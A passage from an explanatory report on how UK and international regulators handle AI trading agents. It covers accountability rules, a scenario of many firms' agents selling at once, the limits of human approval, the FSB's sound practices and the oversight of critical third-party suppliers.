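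The Committee had asked for stress tests that prepared firms, and Breeden's reply met only part of that demand. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was using scenario analysis to explore how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. It planned to use the results in its wider stress tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might herd and amplify a crisis. Both projects could improve the Bank's understanding, but neither would show a particular bank or fund how its own agents would cope with a crash.

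Breeden also noted that many respondents to the 2022 paper saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, and that industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. This is good evidence that the rules do not stop firms from using AI, but much weaker evidence that they would contain a sell-off. Firms also have an interest in keeping rules they already know how to follow.

The Committee's case was strongest on suppliers. Parliament had created the power to oversee them in 2023, and the regulators had finished the detailed rules in November 2024, but the Treasury had not yet named any company for oversight when Breeden wrote her letter. It is harder to blame the Bank for having no rule on trading agents, because hardly any firms were using them to choose trades at the time.

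### From the April letter to the June speech

In both the letter and the speech, Breeden described the herding simulations and suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy, but she proposed no new rule. She had also told the Committee in April that the Bank was reviewing its technology-agnostic approach and whether "further action or guardrails might be needed", so the idea that rules might have to change was not new in June.

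Her account of the existing rules did change. In April she wrote that the Bank had taken steps to keep regulation "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective". In June she stressed that the frameworks predated autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically check everything an agent did. She had not made either point in the letter, or mentioned the market-wide kill switch.

Some of this difference probably reflects the audience. In April, Breeden was answering a charge of inaction and had good reason to emphasise what the Bank had done, whereas a conference of central bankers is a good place to raise unsolved problems. But circumstances had also changed, and Breeden told the conference that advances in AI had "surprised" the Bank that spring.

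By November the FPC was a little firmer than Breeden had been in June. In the Bank of England's Record of its meeting, the committee called existing governance and safeguards "an important foundation". It also judged that firms' controls would need to evolve as agents became faster and more autonomous, and that someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. It did not say who would do this or when.

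### One sale under the current rules

Suppose a UK bank uses an agent to manage a portfolio that includes the supermarket chain's shares. The agent may sell up to £5 million of these shares a day. After the profit warning, the price drops 5%, and the agent sells its full £5 million over the afternoon. As in the earlier example of order limits, this pushes the price down a further 0.1%. The bank had tested the agent, staff were watching it, and it stayed within every limit.

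The bank is responsible for the sale, because an agent is not a legal person and its orders are the bank's orders. The bank cannot pass this responsibility to the company that supplied the LLM. Under RTS 6, the regulation on algorithmic trading, a firm stays fully responsible for trading software it buys.

| Rules | What they require | Likely result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers regime | A named manager takes reasonable steps to control each part of the business | The manager has to explain the sale but faces no penalty |
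| Algorithmic trading rules | Testing, order limits, live monitoring, a kill switch, and systems that do not contribute to a disorderly market | The bank has complied, since a small further fall after real news is not disorder |
| Model risk principles | The bank keeps a list of its models, ranks them by risk, and has independent staff check them | The bank has complied if it treated the agent as a model |

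Under the senior managers regime, each important part of a financial firm has a named person in charge. Regulators can penalise that person in two main ways. They can show that the manager personally broke the conduct rules, for instance by failing to take reasonable steps to control the business, or that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Neither applies here, because the bank broke no rule and the manager prepared properly. The regime still ensures that someone has to answer questions about the sale.

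The legal result could be different if the LLM's supplier had released an update a week earlier and nobody at the bank had reviewed it. The agent would place the same orders and the price would fall by the same 0.1%, but the bank would probably have broken the rules on testing and material changes, and its manager could be liable too. Penalties under these rules depend on how well the bank prepared rather than on the harm to the market, which depends on how much the agent sold.

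It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps when the trader is an LLM. One conduct rule requires senior managers to delegate their responsibilities only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively. A manager who gives a human trader's job to an agent has delegated it to something that is not a person. The FCA could reasonably read the rule as requiring the manager to oversee whoever runs the agent, but the manager would still have to guess how much testing was enough. The Committee demanded guidance on individual accountability to address this kind of uncertainty.

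The algorithmic trading rules are more precise, but they address an older danger, that of a program flooding an exchange with orders by mistake. Firms must check that their systems can handle twice as many messages as in their busiest period of the past six months, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds. These are sensible protections against that danger, but an agent that places a few modest orders during an afternoon would never trigger them, even if dozens of other agents were doing the same.

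The model risk principles come closest to covering how an LLM reaches its decisions. Breeden told the Committee that they were not specific to any technology but deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them in 2026. Supervisors had also discussed with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms how the principles apply to explaining a model's decisions and monitoring it over time. However, the principles are supervisory expectations for banks, so hedge funds and ordinary fund managers do not have to follow them.

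The existing rules are therefore easiest to apply to banks. A fund manager that trades through a broker may fall outside parts of the algorithmic trading rules, which leaves the broker to check the orders. A hedge fund run from the United States may have no senior manager who answers to UK regulators. Funds like these do much of the borrowing that worries the Bank of England.

### When forty firms all comply

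Now suppose forty firms have similar agents with the same £5 million limit, and all the agents sell up to it that afternoon. Together they sell £200 million of shares, which lowers the price by 4%. If k is 0.5, forced selling by indebted investors doubles the fall to 8%. Each firm has the same defence the bank had.

The rule that comes closest to prohibiting this requires firms to have systems that do not contribute to a disorderly market. An 8% fall on top of the original 5% might well count as disorder. But each firm could fairly reply that its own sales moved the price by 0.1% and that it could not see what the other thirty-nine were about to do. Regulators would find it hard to penalise a firm for failing to act on information it had no way of getting.

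Regulators have some powers over the market as a whole. Exchanges can halt trading, and in an emergency the FCA can restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares). A short-selling ban would not stop these agents, because they are selling shares their firms own. Laws against market abuse and collusion do not apply either, since nobody misled anyone or coordinated with a rival. The FPC exists to deal with such combined effects, and in its November judgement it acknowledged that "individually intended actions" could still produce destabilising outcomes. It can recommend that the FCA write a rule, but had not done so for trading agents.

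A rule aimed at the combined effect would have to change something that each firm controls. If the FCA cut every firm's daily limit from £5 million to £2 million, for example, the forty agents could sell only £80 million, and the price would fall by 1.6% before any forced selling. The firms would take longer to sell a falling share, and some of their clients would lose more. The FCA would also have to know which firms' agents were likely to sell together, which it could learn only by testing them together.

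The Bank's most developed plan for limiting combined selling has nothing to do with AI. It concerns the gilt repo market, where hedge funds borrow cash against gilts. A lender usually protects itself with a "haircut", lending less than the gilts are worth. The size of the haircut determines how much a fund can buy:

**largest possible holding = fund's own money / haircut**

A fund with £10 million of its own money can hold £100 million of gilts if the haircut is 10%, and £500 million if it is 2%. At 2%, a 1% fall in gilt prices wipes out half of the fund's own money. The FPC observed in November that haircuts in part of this market were low and often zero.

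The Bank is considering minimum haircuts and wider use of central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender. It plans to publish a roadmap in the first half of 2027. Like other limits on borrowing, higher haircuts would reduce k in the gilt market. They would not directly affect shares such as the supermarket's, where investors borrow in other ways.

### Why a person cannot approve every trade

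Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's orders would be impractical. Suppose a firm runs 50 agents and each makes a decision every four minutes, as in the Texas A&M simulation. Together they would make about 6,400 decisions over the London Stock Exchange's trading day of eight and a half hours. If a person needs two minutes to check each decision properly, the firm would need 25 people checking full-time.

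In a crash, the decisions would also arrive together. If all 50 agents proposed a sale in the same minute, even those 25 people would take four minutes to clear the queue, and by then the prices they were checking would be out of date. On quiet days the problem is boredom, because someone who has approved thousands of sensible orders in a row is unlikely to check the next one carefully.

Approval would not solve the forty-firm problem either. Each reviewer would see only one agent proposing to sell a modest number of shares in a company that had just announced bad news, and would reasonably approve the sale.

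A more practical arrangement is for people to set the terms on which an agent trades, then step in when something unusual happens. The bank could let its agent sell up to £1 million an hour and require approval for anything beyond that, or for any sale after the price has fallen by 10%. The limit has to apply to the hour's total, or the agent could stay below it by splitting a large sale into small ones. A separate program should enforce the limit, so that it still works when the LLM misinterprets its instructions.

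The bank would also need records of which version of the agent placed each order, what information it used and what limits applied. These records would be most useful when compared across firms, because a regulator could then see, for example, that forty agents had sold after reading the same announcement. A named manager would be responsible for the agent's limits and testing, and should have the agent retested whenever the supplier updates the LLM, because approval of the old version is little use once a new one is trading.

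These measures would make it much easier to find and correct a faulty agent. But unless regulators used the records and tests to examine firms together, the measures would not prevent a wave of selling in which each agent acts prudently.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

International regulators have reached similar conclusions about human review. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the Bank's governor Andrew Bailey chairs, published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that the draft's recommendations on oversight reflected the limits of what people can review at scale, and that the FSB was pointing banks towards using AI to monitor AI.

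A monitoring program could check all 6,400 of the firm's daily decisions and pass a few dozen to a person. But if the monitor ran on the same LLM as the agents, both might misread the supermarket's announcement in the same way, and the monitor might approve the sales. A simple program that compared orders with fixed limits would catch fewer kinds of error but would not repeat the LLM's mistakes.

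The first four practices cover governance across the institution, the next six cover the development and use of AI systems, and the last two cover cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards for agents.

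DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported that the FSB published the final version in October. According to Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, that version still contains 12 practices that institutions "should consider". The FSB cannot make rules for firms, so the practices will bind a trading firm only if national regulators adopt them.

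The practices could still matter in the UK. If the FCA had to judge whether a senior manager had taken reasonable steps with an AI agent, a published international list of sound practices would be an obvious place to start. But the three groups of practices cover how an institution runs its own AI and deals with its suppliers, so a firm could follow all 12 practices and still be one of the forty.

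### Oversight of shared suppliers

The UK's regime for critical third parties covers suppliers whose failure or disruption could affect many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, then oversee them jointly.

The first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three companies that supply payment or other financial technology, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

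This met the Committee's deadline for the major cloud providers but only partly for AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models as well as computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable LLMs, were not among the nine. The Treasury can add more companies, but HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* reported that the Treasury told the Committee it expected to designate "only a small number".

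The regime is limited mainly by its purpose. Regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that a designated company provides to UK financial firms, and designation is not the same as authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. This oversight would help if an LLM provider's service failed during a crash and every agent that relied on it stopped buying, but much less if the service worked perfectly and an update made all the agents more likely to sell. Designated suppliers must manage changes to their services carefully, which could catch a faulty update, but an update that worked as the supplier intended might raise no concern.

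Many financial institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to manage investments. BlackRock's designation now lets regulators ask whether its critical services would survive a cyber attack, but the regime was not designed to assess whether investors who use the same platform tend to sell at the same time. The FPC recognised this sort of limit in November, when it judged that the regime would "only partially address some risks" from frontier AI.

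The EU has a similar regime with a longer list. Its regulators designated 19 technology companies in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). That regime is also about the resilience of technology, so a regulator could not learn from either list whether agents trade alike.

### What the authorities had decided by December 2026

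UK authorities had made firm decisions about suppliers but not about trading agents. They had designated nine companies and set a date in March 2027 for firms to start reporting the outside suppliers they depend on. On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA had also proposed new expectations for managing cyber risk. The Record of the FPC's meeting that day contains no proposal for a rule on AI trading agents.

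Policy on agents was moving faster in payments and consumer finance than in trading. Breeden said in June that the Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should adapt to purchases by AI agents. The FCA's AI review, launched in January, covers retail financial services. In November the FPC said, of agents that act for consumers, that questions of accountability, liability and redress "needed to be addressed rapidly". It makes sense to deal with consumer agents first, because a shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing may have no contract or law that clearly settles who pays, whereas a bank is already responsible for the consequences of its agent's trades.

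No rule specifically for AI trading agents appears to be in force or formally proposed in the UK, the EU or the US. The EU's algorithmic trading rules apply to agents as they do to older programs, and the US rule on brokers' order checks applies whatever kind of system places the order. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI, but not trading.

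In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed detailed rules for algorithmic traders, including access for officials to their source code. Trading firms objected strongly to handing over their most valuable secrets. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. A regulator that wanted copies of firms' AI agents to test together would probably face the same objection.
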